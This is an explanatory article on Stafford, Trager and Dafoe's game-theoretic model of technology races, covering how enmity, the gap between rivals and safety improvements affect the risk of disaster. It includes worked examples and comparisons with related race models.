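# Eoghan Stafford's findings on when technology races erode or preserve AI safety

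## The question and the model

A technology race is a contest in which rivals each try to be first to build and use a new technology, such as a nuclear bomb or a military application of artificial intelligence. Some of these technologies can go wrong in ways that hurt the winner as badly as the loser. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) use game theory to ask when two states in such a race deploy the technology before they have learned how to do so safely. The answer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how good the weaker side's technology is. A close race between bitter enemies can be safer than one in which a capable state has fallen behind, but the close race is the more dangerous one when the rivals are less hostile, if there is any danger. They also find that hostility never lowers the risk, and that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance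 of disaster.

Most people would expect a "race to the bottom". Safety precautions take time or reduce performance, and a rival who takes fewer of them may finish first, so each side cuts back on safety and gives the other a reason to cut back further. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes. Each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The competitor with the highest score wins, and then avoids disaster with a probability equal to the safety level it picked. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the score is capability minus safety, so even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. Under that rule, the pressure to cut safety is greatest between equally capable competitors, because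 a slight cut can turn a loser into a winner. A competitor with a large lead in capability can be careful and still win.

Stafford and colleagues accept the finding, documented in a long literature, that competition breeds risk-taking, but they thought the literature didn't explain when the effect is strong and when it is weak. They begin with the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until the Trinity test of 1945, which they ran anyway. They pressed on partly because they feared a German bomb. That can't have been the only reason, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was plainly losing, as Daniel Ellsberg observed in a passage cited by Emery and colleagues.

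### The paper and its authors

The work first circulated in 2021 as a working paper called "International Strategic Dynamics of Technology Races With Safety-Performance Tradeoffs". That version already contained the central finding. Emery and colleagues describe it as a model in which a larger gap between the players raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The later draft is dated November 2022 and is marked "Preliminary. Please do not cite or distribute without permission", although the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, hosts it openly. GovAI's page for *Safety Not Guaranteed* has a slightly different subtitle.

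The Stafford paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. Trager's publication list at CERIS, a Brussels school of international relations, lists it under 2022 without naming a journal. Dafoe's list of selected work omits it, though that list is not meant to be complete. A companion paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu et al., 2024), was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It is the finished form of the Emery draft, and it still cites the Stafford paper as a 2021 working paper.

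Eoghan Stafford was a research scholar at GovAI in July 2022, according to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft on technology-sharing pacts. Robert Trager was then an associate professor of political science at UCLA. Allan Dafoe, previously at GovAI, works at Google DeepMind. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), which Stafford co-authored, is easy to confuse with this work, but it is an online tool for exploring a separate model.

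### The rules of the race

Each of the two players has a technical knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of each period, both players see both levels, though some of the companion work relaxes this assumption. They then simultaneously choose whether to wait or to *implement*, which means building a version of the technology and using it to try to win. If the race is still on when the period ends, each player below level 3 independently moves up a level with probability α. The player who is behind can therefore catch up or overtake by luck, and neither player can change the pace of progress.

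A player at level 2 can wait, implement fully by deploying the most capable version its knowledge allows, or implement partially by deploying a version one level less capable, which it understands better. A player at level 1 can only wait or implement fully, because it has no less capable version to deploy.

Real choices of this kind do not always have to involve new hardware. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made the weapons more useful in a war, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

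An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster, or have no effect, as when a new weapon has a design flaw or the target has a defence against it. The chance of disaster depends only on how close to its limit the player is working. Full implementation carries the risk δ0 and partial implementation the smaller risk δ1. The chance of no effect depends on how capable the technology is, and is σ1 for level 1 and the smaller σ2 for level 2. The remaining probability is the chance of winning. The table shows the odds for a player who gets to make its attempt, with values from one of the paper's charts (δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75) and σ1 set at 0.86, which the paper's assumptions allow.

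| Attempt | Disaster | Nothing | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, full implementation | δ0 = 11% | σ1 = 86% | 3% |
| Level 2, partial implementation | δ1 = 1% | σ1 = 86% | 13% |
| Level 2, full implementation | δ0 = 11% | σ2 = 75% | 14% |
| Level 3, any implementation | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the top two rows, both players deploy technology of the same capability, but the laggard is working at its limit and runs eleven times the risk of the player who knows more. Stafford and colleagues picture the more knowledgeable player as using a more sophisticated design that does the same job more safely.

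Going from partial to full implementation raises a level 2 player's chance of winning by one percentage point and the risk of disaster by ten. This is the safety-performance tradeoff, which is steep with these numbers. The authors restrict the parameters so that the more capable version always wins at least slightly more often, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to take the extra risk.

If both players implement in the same period, the one deploying the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt has no effect. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides who goes first. This turn order gives players a second motive for boldness, because a player who wins at once also stops its rival from causing a disaster. The authors doubt that the turn order matters much to their results, because winning in one period prevents the rival from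 causing a disaster in later periods anyway.

Level 3 represents mastery. A player who reaches it can't cause a disaster or fail, so it deploys its best version and wins, or has an even chance of winning if both players arrive together. All the danger therefore comes from what players do before then. This assumption is generous because it means somebody always benefits from being patient, and one extension of the model drops it.

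### What the players want

Winning is worth 0 to a player, losing costs e, and a disaster costs each player 1, whoever caused it. The authors call e the *enmity* between the rivals. It lies strictly between 0 and 1. (They also need a payoff for a race that never ends, and set its cost above 0 and below e.)

Because e is below 1, each side would rather lose than share in a disaster. In the paper's example, the leaders of two nuclear powers might each prefer a world run by the other to one in which nuclear war has annihilated both countries. The model therefore excludes governments that would rather see everyone ruined than let an enemy win. It also uses the same e for both players, so it doesn't cover a race between a frightened state and a relaxed one.

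Stafford's paper is about the timing and boldness of deployment. In its model, being safe means waiting or deploying something below one's limit, and cutting corners means deploying the best thing one has before understanding it. Nobody spends money on safety, research moves at a fixed rate, and effort carries no penalty. In the model by Emery and colleagues, by contrast, each player decides how much to invest in safety and gives up performance in return. Stafford's results therefore shouldn't be read as claims about how large a safety team a state or a company would pay for.

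### Which outcomes the authors report

To predict behaviour, the authors look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither player would do better by changing only their own plan. They consider only symmetric equilibria, in which both players follow the same plan, though the plan may call for different actions depending on whether a player is ahead or behind. They also exclude plans that involve choosing actions at random.

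In the model, a plan responds only to the players' current knowledge levels, not to what happened earlier. Economists call an equilibrium in such plans Markov-perfect. Once a player reaches level 3, the rest is settled, so a plan only has to specify what to do when ahead at level 2, behind at level 1, or tied at level 2. The *gap state* has one player at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the *tie state* has both at level 2. With so few situations to cover, there are only 18 possible plans.

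They adopt the restriction because it lets them trace changes in risk to material facts that a government might be able to alter, such as how bad losing would be or the odds of a failed attempt. But it also prevents players from making deals. In their work on sharing pacts, Stafford and Trager point out that players in a Markov-perfect equilibrium cannot keep up cooperation by threatening to punish a cheat, so they drop the restriction there. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) solve for the Markov-perfect equilibria of a race between two firms, then bound the probability of disaster across a wider class of equilibria in which firms may react to each other's past conduct.

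Even with these restrictions, the same race sometimes has more than one equilibrium. When it does, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest overall disaster risk, which is the chance that the race ends in disaster at any point rather than the risk of a single attempt. They call these equilibria "best-case scenarios" and concede that real rivals may not settle on the safest one. Their risk figures are therefore minimums, and the risk could be much higher between two states that distrust each other.

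### When two level rivals wait

In the simplest case, two players are tied at level 2 and both plan to wait. Eventually one of them reaches level 3 and wins, and each is equally likely to do so. There is no disaster, and each player expects a payoff of −e/2.

Suppose one player breaks ranks for a single period and implements partially. With probability δ1 it causes a disaster, which costs it 1. With probability σ1 nothing happens and it is back where it started, expecting −e/2. Otherwise it wins and pays nothing. Its expected payoff is −δ1 − σ1·e/2. Waiting is at least as good when

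−e/2 ≥ −δ1 − σ1·e/2, which rearranges to e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1.

The left side is the incentive to gamble, which is how bad losing is multiplied by the chance that an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race. The right side is twice the risk of disaster from that attempt. The speed of research, α, does not appear because players lose nothing by waiting and are evenly matched at any speed. Strictly, a player must also not want to implement fully, which adds the condition e(1 − σ2) ≤ 2δ0. With the numbers in the table, this second condition holds easily whenever the first does.

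With those numbers, both players wait only if enmity is below about 0.14. At e = 0.1, waiting is worth −0.05 and a partial attempt −0.053, so both wait. At e = 0.3, waiting is worth −0.15 and a partial attempt −0.139, so both implement partially, period after period. If α is 0.01, as in the paper's chart, the 1% risk from a single attempt builds up to an overall disaster risk of nearly 7%, and each player expects about −0.21, which is worse than if both had waited. Two evenly matched rivals can therefore fall into a race to the bottom in this model.

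The milder case can also be dangerous. At e = 0.1, a player who expects its rival to gamble on partial implementation does better by doing the same (about −0.114, against −0.120 for holding back), so there is one equilibrium in which both gamble and another in which both hold back. By the paper's convention, the risk in this race is zero, but two rivals who each expected the other to gamble would run the same risk of nearly 7% as the more hostile pair. This fits the paper's computations, in which the gap between the safest and most dangerous equilibrium is widest when the temptation to gamble is moderate and players hold back only if they expect the other to.

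The inequality e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1 is also the no-risk condition in Proposition 2, which extends it to races that start with a gap, given some limits on the other parameters. A laggard in such a race would have to run the larger risk δ0 to deploy the same level-1 technology, which deters it when enmity is this low. But a laggard also lacks the even chance of winning that makes competitors in a tie more willing to wait, and this matters more as enmity rises.

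## The size of the lead and the enmity between rivals

A laggard's higher risk discourages it from gambling, while its poor odds of winning by patience push it the other way. Which of the two wins depends on enmity and on low-tech performance, the paper's name for the chance 1 − σ1 that a level-1 attempt ends the race. In Proposition 2, Stafford and colleagues multiply the two and compare the product with a threshold, τ:

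- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, there is no risk in either state.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, the tie state is riskier than the gap state.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above τ, the gap state is riskier than the tie state.

The threshold lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1. The proof requires δ1 to be low, δ0 to be intermediate, and the rate of progress α to be either low enough or high enough. The full risk must be low enough that a desperate laggard will sometimes take it, and high enough that tied players prefer the safer, less capable version.

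These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If δ1 is high, tied players wait, so either the gap is more dangerous than the tie or neither carries any risk. If both risks are low, players implement fully at every stage, but the tie is still safer when enmity and low-tech performance are high, because someone is more likely to win or reach level 3 before a disaster. For other values, the authors use numerical calculations, in which the pattern seems to hold unless δ0 is far above δ1 or level-2 technology performs poorly.

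### Hopeless, desperate and caught-up laggards

The authors compare the players to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up. One who is neck and neck with the leader has a fair chance of winning honestly and won't risk being caught cheating. The danger comes from a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cutting a corner.

In the model, a hopeless laggard has technology so weak that even a reckless attempt would probably not win. It waits, so any danger comes from the leader or arises if the laggard catches up. A capable but desperate laggard has a real chance of winning from behind and hates losing enough to try. A laggard that has caught up can get the same performance at the lower risk δ1, so it becomes less reckless.

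The laggard in the two-player model always trails by exactly one level, so "hopeless" and "capable" describe how good level-1 technology is, rather than how far behind the laggard is. The authors expect rivals to become more cautious as the gap shrinks, even before they are tied. The model can only compare a gap with a tie, though, because its levels are whole numbers.

### A worked example

The paper's chart of gap and tie risks varies enmity and low-tech performance and keeps everything else at the values used for the table of odds. The figures below set low-tech performance at 0.14. They are calculated from the paper's rules and do not appear in the paper.

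Suppose the leader implements partially in every period and the laggard must choose between waiting and joining in. Each player's attempt has the same 14% chance of ending the race, so joining in mostly changes whose attempt ends it. The leader's attempt costs the laggard δ1 for the chance of disaster, plus e(1 − σ1 − δ1) for the chance that the leader wins. The laggard's own attempt costs it δ0, since winning costs nothing. When progress is slow, the laggard therefore gambles roughly when

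δ1 + e(1 − σ1 − δ1) > δ0.

At e = 0.9 the left side is 0.127 and the right side is 0.11, so the laggard gambles. At e = 0.5 the left side is only 0.075, so the laggard waits. The laggard switches from waiting to gambling at an enmity of about 0.79, allowing for the small chance of progress in each period.

| Enmity | Leader in the gap state | Laggard | Overall risk from a gap | Overall risk from a tie |
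|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | waits | waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | implements partially | waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | implements partially | gambles | 40.7% | 6.8% |

The last row can be checked by dividing the chance of a disaster in each period by the chance that the race ends in that period. When both players make attempts from the gap state, these chances are about 11.2% and 27.5%, which gives roughly 41%. In the tie state, the race is equally likely to end, but the chance of a disaster is only 1.9%, which gives just under 7%.

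At e = 0.5 the tie is very slightly riskier. All attempts in both states are partial, and about one in fourteen of those that end the race is a disaster. The tie is riskier because two players are making attempts, which leaves less time for anyone to reach level 3. Proposition 2 is only about which risk is larger, so its middle case can cover a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. By contrast, the desperate laggard in this example multiplies the risk by six.

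The result is also sensitive to the laggard's technology. If low-tech performance drops from 0.14 to 0.12, the laggard's chance of winning with a single attempt falls from 3% to 1%. At e = 0.9, the laggard then waits, and the overall risk from a gap falls from 41% to 7.8%.

### What enmity does

In the table, overall risk never falls as enmity rises. Stafford and colleagues find that throughout their model, more enmity either raises the minimum overall risk or leaves it unchanged, a result they call "quite robust". In their example, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might. Most of the other parameters can either raise or lower risk.

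Reducing enmity lowers the risk in steps, though. In the example, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 has no effect, because the laggard still gambles. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.75 cuts the risk posed by a gap from 41% to under 7%. A modest improvement in relations could therefore look useless until it is enough to stop the laggard from gambling.

The desperate laggard in this example is also a rather extreme case. Eleven of every fourteen attempts that end the race end it in disaster, so the laggard gambles only if it thinks losing is almost as bad as a shared disaster. A laggard gambles at lower enmity when its technology works better relative to its danger. In another of the paper's charts, level-1 technology ends the race half the time, and a laggard gambles at an enmity of just 0.3 as long as the full risk is below about 17%.

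### Why the older model gives the opposite answer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, the report version of their 2016 article, reach a different conclusion about close races. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is

min(1, lead/enmity).

If the leader has a safety level of s and a capability lead of Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team stops trying to overtake once es is no more than Δ, so the leader can set its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives the leader a safety level of one half, and a lead of 0.9 makes it perfectly safe. An exact tie gives a safety level of zero, which means certain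 disaster, however mild the enmity.

Enmity is dangerous in both models, so they differ only on the effect of the lead. One reason is that the highest score always wins in the older model, so a team that is too far behind can't win however reckless it is, whereas in the newer model it can still win by luck. Another is that Armstrong and colleagues have every team choose only once, so no team can hold back until the technology is safer. In the newer model, that prospect restrains tied players. Finally, only the winner, not a losing team, can cause a disaster for everyone in the older model.

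Each model fits only some close races. The older one fits contests in which a small advantage is decisive and safety requires a one-time sacrifice, while the newer one fits contests in which rivals can try repeatedly, success is uncertain and there is something to gain by learning.

### Changing the assumptions

Stafford and colleagues test their results with three extensions. In the first, a disaster harms only the player who causes it. For example, the American military rushed from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Players no longer have a reason to act early to stop a rival's disaster, but Proposition 2 still holds because losing the race still harms them.

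The second extension removes the perfectly safe level, so a player working at its limit runs the full risk even at level 3. This gives players less reason to be patient. The extension also allows a gap of two levels, which is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but safer than either of them when enmity or low-tech performance is low.

In the third extension, three players compete. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. The first and third extensions are illustrated with numerical examples, which are weaker evidence than a proof across all parameters.

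Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, offer a little evidence on how people behave when the risk is private. They analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the player's chance of losing everything after a win or tie. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option. This is consistent with the idea that laggards take desperate risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full specifications (p = 0.048, against 0.113), and it reversed after a player's own unsafe choice. The rival's previous choice was a better predictor than the size of the lead. The experimenters had not planned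 these analyses, and the results did not support the two hypotheses they had planned to test.

Two other assumptions are harder to relax. The first is that research moves at a fixed speed and costs nothing. If staying in the race were expensive, a state might deploy early to end it. The authors think this would be rare, because states can usually switch to other sources of advantage and can't easily turn most of their resources into research. The second is that a laggard never ends the race by giving up. If it could, the authors would expect corner-cutting to peak around the time the laggard is deciding whether to quit, because extra effort matters most then.

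Fudenberg and Koh do let players control their speed. Each of their two firms can race, pause or move at a speed in between, while safety research advances at its own pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. In one kind of equilibrium, the follower races while the leader holds back until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. This happens only if the risk is high enough, and the leader may race forever if safety research is too far behind. In their numerical example, slowing down for a rival that will never reciprocate lowers the leader's payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396, so the leader doesn't slow down.

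Here too, catching up can lead to restraint, but for a different reason. Danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower can race without adding risk until it catches up. The desperate laggard described in Proposition 2 can't arise, because a firm that is behind cannot cause a disaster.

### Preemption, frontrunners and the number of rivals

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), by the finance researcher Tan, studies a race in which the first player to deploy takes most or all of the prize, and a failure ruins both sides equally. At the moment of deployment, the expected loss from disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two roles. Suppose deployment costs 10 and is safe half the time, a disaster means a loss of 100 for each player, and the winner takes everything. A player would deploy once the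 prize exceeded 20, although deploying would lose value on average for any prize below 120. A worse disaster widens the range between these two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", without deterring either player.

That conflicts with the model of Stafford and colleagues, where a worse disaster makes losing look mild by comparison, which lowers e and never raises the risk. The models differ on what happens if a player holds back. Tan assumes in effect that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the rival may hold back too, and either player may learn how to deploy safely. The cancellation therefore describes a race in which restraint has already failed and doesn't show that restraint must fail.

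Tan also considers a player who believes its own technology is safer than its rival's. This belief gives the player an extra incentive to go first, equal to the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in risk. A leader facing a desperate laggard has the same incentive. If the leader's attempt carries a 1% risk of disaster and the laggard's carries 11%, the leader can reduce the risk to both by winning quickly.

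Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. If a racing player wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. In their model, as in the older one, the fear of being overtaken is strongest near parity. But there is also a region they call "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to exploit the pause.

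Their formulas show how a lead can increase the risk of catastrophe. One case is a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, in which a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (an enmity of one third on the scale used here). At parity, a joint pause is stable because neither side gains by breaking it, although a joint race is also stable. If one side leads by 0.2, the only stable outcome is for the frontrunner to pause and the laggard to race. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with zero in the best case at parity. If the catastrophe were less bad, however, parity would produce a race that neither side could escape.

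Adding competitors usually increases the risk in these models. Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are known, extra teams always raise the average risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. With the numbers in the worked example, two tied players can both wait if enmity is below about 0.14. Applying the same rules to three tied players lowers the limit to about 0.11, because each then has only a one-in-three chance of winning by being patient.

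*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of succeeding is negative. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on risk reverses at that critical level. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, explains that extra resources can make a race between a few firms safer by leaving more for safety. The paper models investment rather than deployment, so it complements the three-player extension but does not test it.

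### Whether to change the gap

If a desperate laggard is dangerous, other countries might help it catch up or help the leader pull away until the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that their model supports this when animosity is high, but they caution against treating it as a general recipe. Reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may work better, as may rewards and penalties that discourage both sides from deploying a particular technology. They would use the model to spot dangerous moments and then consider every option. The worked example supports their caution, because a little help could turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one and raise the risk fivefold. An outsider would have to judge the laggard's abilities very precisely to avoid that.

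Stafford and Trager explore a bargain that keeps the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side cheats, the race resumes. When the everyday benefits of research are small, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because a laggard with no hope of winning will accept a deal or drop out. When those benefits are larger and the stakes are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, it works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three discoveries ahead no longer needs to share. Cash payments can't replace sharing in the bargain, because the leader would stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to threaten it. Shared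 knowledge keeps the laggard able to race. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

The United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China in 2022 to keep the Chinese military from using advanced chips in new weapons. In the model, the effect of such controls on safety depends on how far behind they leave China's developers. The model implies that developers with no realistic chance of winning will wait, and that the risk will be fairly low. But if they are behind and still capable of winning, and enmity is high, the model implies that they will deploy sooner and less safely than they would have as equals.

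## When making a technology safer raises or lowers the risk

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. Each attempt with a given version becomes less likely to cause a disaster. But a version that used to be too dangerous may now be worth the risk, and players who switch to it can end up running more risk than before. This second effect is called risk compensation. The classic example is driving. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on how the effect might apply to AI, cites a 1975 study by Peltzman which found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

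Risk compensation is different from moral hazard, which arises when somebody else bears the harm. Drivers show risk compensation when they speed because their brakes are better, and moral hazard when they speed because an insurer will pay for the damage. In the model, a safety improvement changes the probability of a disaster but not how much a disaster harms each player.

### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 is about the tie state, and about changes in the full implementation risk, δ0, while everything else stays the same. If low-tech performance is in an intermediate range and the partial implementation risk, δ1, is low enough, there is a threshold for δ0:

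- Below the threshold, overall disaster risk rises with δ0, so making the most capable version safer helps.
- At or above the threshold, overall disaster risk is constant, and lower than it is just below the threshold.

When δ0 is above the threshold, nobody uses the most capable version, so making it slightly safer changes nothing. But an improvement that takes δ0 just below the threshold makes the overall risk jump. Stafford and colleagues prove this for races that start tied, and their computations suggest that it also holds for races that start with a gap.

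Two of the paper's charts show such races. Both set σ1 at 0.5, σ2 at 0.05, δ1 at 0.05 and α at 0.25, and plot the lowest overall risk against δ0. Enmity is 0.3 in the first chart and 0.6 in the second. In the first, when δ0 is below about 17%, both players implement fully at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, the leader implements partially, and tied players implement fully. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and tied players implement partially. The overall risk, calculated from the paper's rules, drops from about 18% to 9% at the first switch, and from about 10% to under 4% at the second. If researchers steadily made the technology safer, δ0 would fall and the overall risk would jump at both switches.

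At the second switch, the leader stops implementing partially even though the risk of doing so hasn't changed, because it now expects a milder contest if the laggard catches up and is therefore more willing to wait.

### A worked example

The tie state is easier to work through. The figures below are calculated from the paper's rules, using the same settings as the charts.

If both players implement partially, the chance of a disaster in one period is δ1(1 + σ1), or 7.5%, because the second player gets a turn only if the first attempt has no effect. The race continues with probability σ1²(1 − α)², or about 14.1%, because both attempts must have no effect and neither player can reach level 3. The overall risk is therefore 0.075/(1 − 0.141), or about 8.7%. If both implement fully, the same method gives an overall risk of about 1.05 times δ0.

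Suppose enmity is 0.3 and δ0 is 22%. When both players implement partially, each expects a payoff of −0.224. A player who switched to full implementation for one period would expect −0.234, so neither switches. Now suppose a breakthrough cuts δ0 to 16%. A player who switched alone would then expect −0.174, so both have a reason to switch. Once both implement fully, each is worse off than before the breakthrough, with an expected payoff of −0.293, and the overall risk has risen from 8.7% to 16.8%. To bring the overall risk below its starting level, safety research would have to cut δ0 to under about 8.3%, removing more than three-fifths of the original danger.

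The switch to full implementation comes at a δ0 of about 21% when enmity is 0.3, and about 34% when it is 0.6.

| Full implementation risk (δ0) | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.7% (partial) | 8.7% (partial) |
| 30% | 8.7% (partial) | 31.5% (full) |
| 22% | 8.7% (partial) | 23.1% (full) |
| 16% | 16.8% (full) | 16.8% (full) |
| 8% | 8.4% (full) | 8.4% (full) |

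Cutting δ0 from 30% to 16% nearly doubles the risk between the milder rivals and nearly halves it between the bitter ones. The bitter rivals were already deploying their most dangerous version, so they had no riskier one to switch to. Safety research helps them more because they start out in more danger.

These figures follow the paper's convention of reporting the safest equilibrium, and the choice of equilibrium changes the result. At an enmity of 0.3 and a δ0 of 22%, there is another equilibrium in which both players implement fully and the overall risk is 23.1%. For rivals in that equilibrium, the same breakthrough lowers the risk to 16.8%. The reversal in Proposition 1 is therefore a danger for rivals who are currently showing restraint.

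### The safety-performance tradeoff model

The web app mentioned earlier is based on a separate working paper from August 2022 by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. Trager and colleagues introduce it with a hypothetical puzzle. A breakthrough makes it possible to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns how. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are just as risky as before.

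In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises the curve. A company could keep its performance the same and be safer, but it could also give up some of that added safety to outperform its rivals. Competition can lead companies to give up the entire safety gain.

Companies can trade extra safety for performance only up to a point, which Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, calls a performance boundary. At that point, further performance becomes prohibitively expensive, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are more likely to be there already, much like the bitter rivals in the table. With more cautious companies, the total risk may not fall unless the improvement is large.

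Modeling Cooperation also lists three cases in which safety work can reduce risk without a breakthrough of that size: when the safety insight doesn't carry over to higher-performing systems, when it helps only the leader, and when it helps the laggard while the leader is already at the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself pushes the boundary outwards, which would allow some risk compensation even at the boundary.

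### Whether a net increase is realistic

In its web-app announcement, Modeling Cooperation calls a net increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the tradeoff model, a net increase requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. Stafford and colleagues find a net increase under different conditions, but their result may depend on having so few versions of the technology in their model.

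The sharp jumps in risk probably depend on there being only a few versions of the technology. In the worked example, a player who wants something more capable than the partial version must go from a 5% chance of disaster to about 21%. If there were many versions in between, players could take on a little more risk at a time, and the jumps would presumably become a gradual rise.

The increase itself can occur without discrete versions, as a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, makes it possible to show. Two firms advance their technology continuously until they choose to stop for good, and only further development creates danger. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as its profits grow proportionally faster than the rate at which disaster threatens. Suppose technology advances one level a year, profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the yearly disaster rate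 is 0.05 times the level reached. The firms stop at level 4, after running a total disaster risk of about 33%. If safety research halves the danger at every level, they continue to level 8, and the total risk rises to about 55%. (These numbers are an illustration of the paper's stopping rule, not a forecast.)

Even a single lab with no rivals can behave like this. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a lab chooses a level of capability, C, after outsiders have done an amount of safety work, S. In one version of the model, the lab survives with probability e^(−C/S) and receives C + k if it does, where k is the value of life without AI compared with a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. With k equal to 1, the survival probability is 100% when S is 1, but falls to 61% when S is 2 and 47% when S is 4. Safety work makes a dangerous technology worth using. Aeroplanes,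 for example, would cause fewer deaths if they were still too unsafe for anyone to fly.

Aeroplanes also show why the effect eventually reverses. Once aeroplanes were in wide use, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, so further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight. The essay therefore predicts that when the benefits of capability are limited, increasing safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. Racing drivers, who can often win by going slightly faster, seem to offset safety improvements by taking more risks much more than airlines do.

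"Highly unlikely" is therefore too strong as a general verdict, though it may be right about the model it describes. The effect of making a technology safer depends on how much more capability developers would want if risk were no obstacle. If they would want a lot more, they have plenty of room to offset a safety improvement by increasing capability.

### Recent models and evidence

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain competing labs would cancel by racing faster. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. In the baseline they spend 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, that chance would fall to 63%. Instead, the labs raise their spending on capability research to 61%, and the chance falls only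 to 66%. Across the larger gains tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit, so the risk still falls. These figures depend on a scenario whose main inputs, including the 75%, are judgments.

The kind of safety progress can matter as well as the amount. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, making an unsafe lead less deadly encourages racing, while faster safety research encourages restraint. Two firms can keep their capabilities level with safety research, which is called pacing, only if getting ahead of it is dangerous enough. Suppose the profit rates are those in one of their examples, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead. Pacing then requires a disaster rate of at least 0.5, and racing is an equilibrium only up to a rate of 1. At a rate of 1.2, the firms can pace and racing is not an equilibrium,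 but cutting the rate to 0.4 makes pacing impossible. Speeding up safety research to three-quarters of the firms' top speed makes pacing possible again, because it lowers the minimum disaster rate for pacing to 0.25.

There is little behavioural evidence on risk compensation. In the race experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han, the maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If people adjusted strongly to danger, the 90% group should have played more safely than the 60% group, but the two did not differ significantly. Many participants chose the unsafe option even at 90%. This is only weak evidence against strong compensation, since the risk was private and the participants were not running AI companies. Claims about actual developers are mostly conjecture. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them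 more reliable, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise.

### Compute prices and spending on safety

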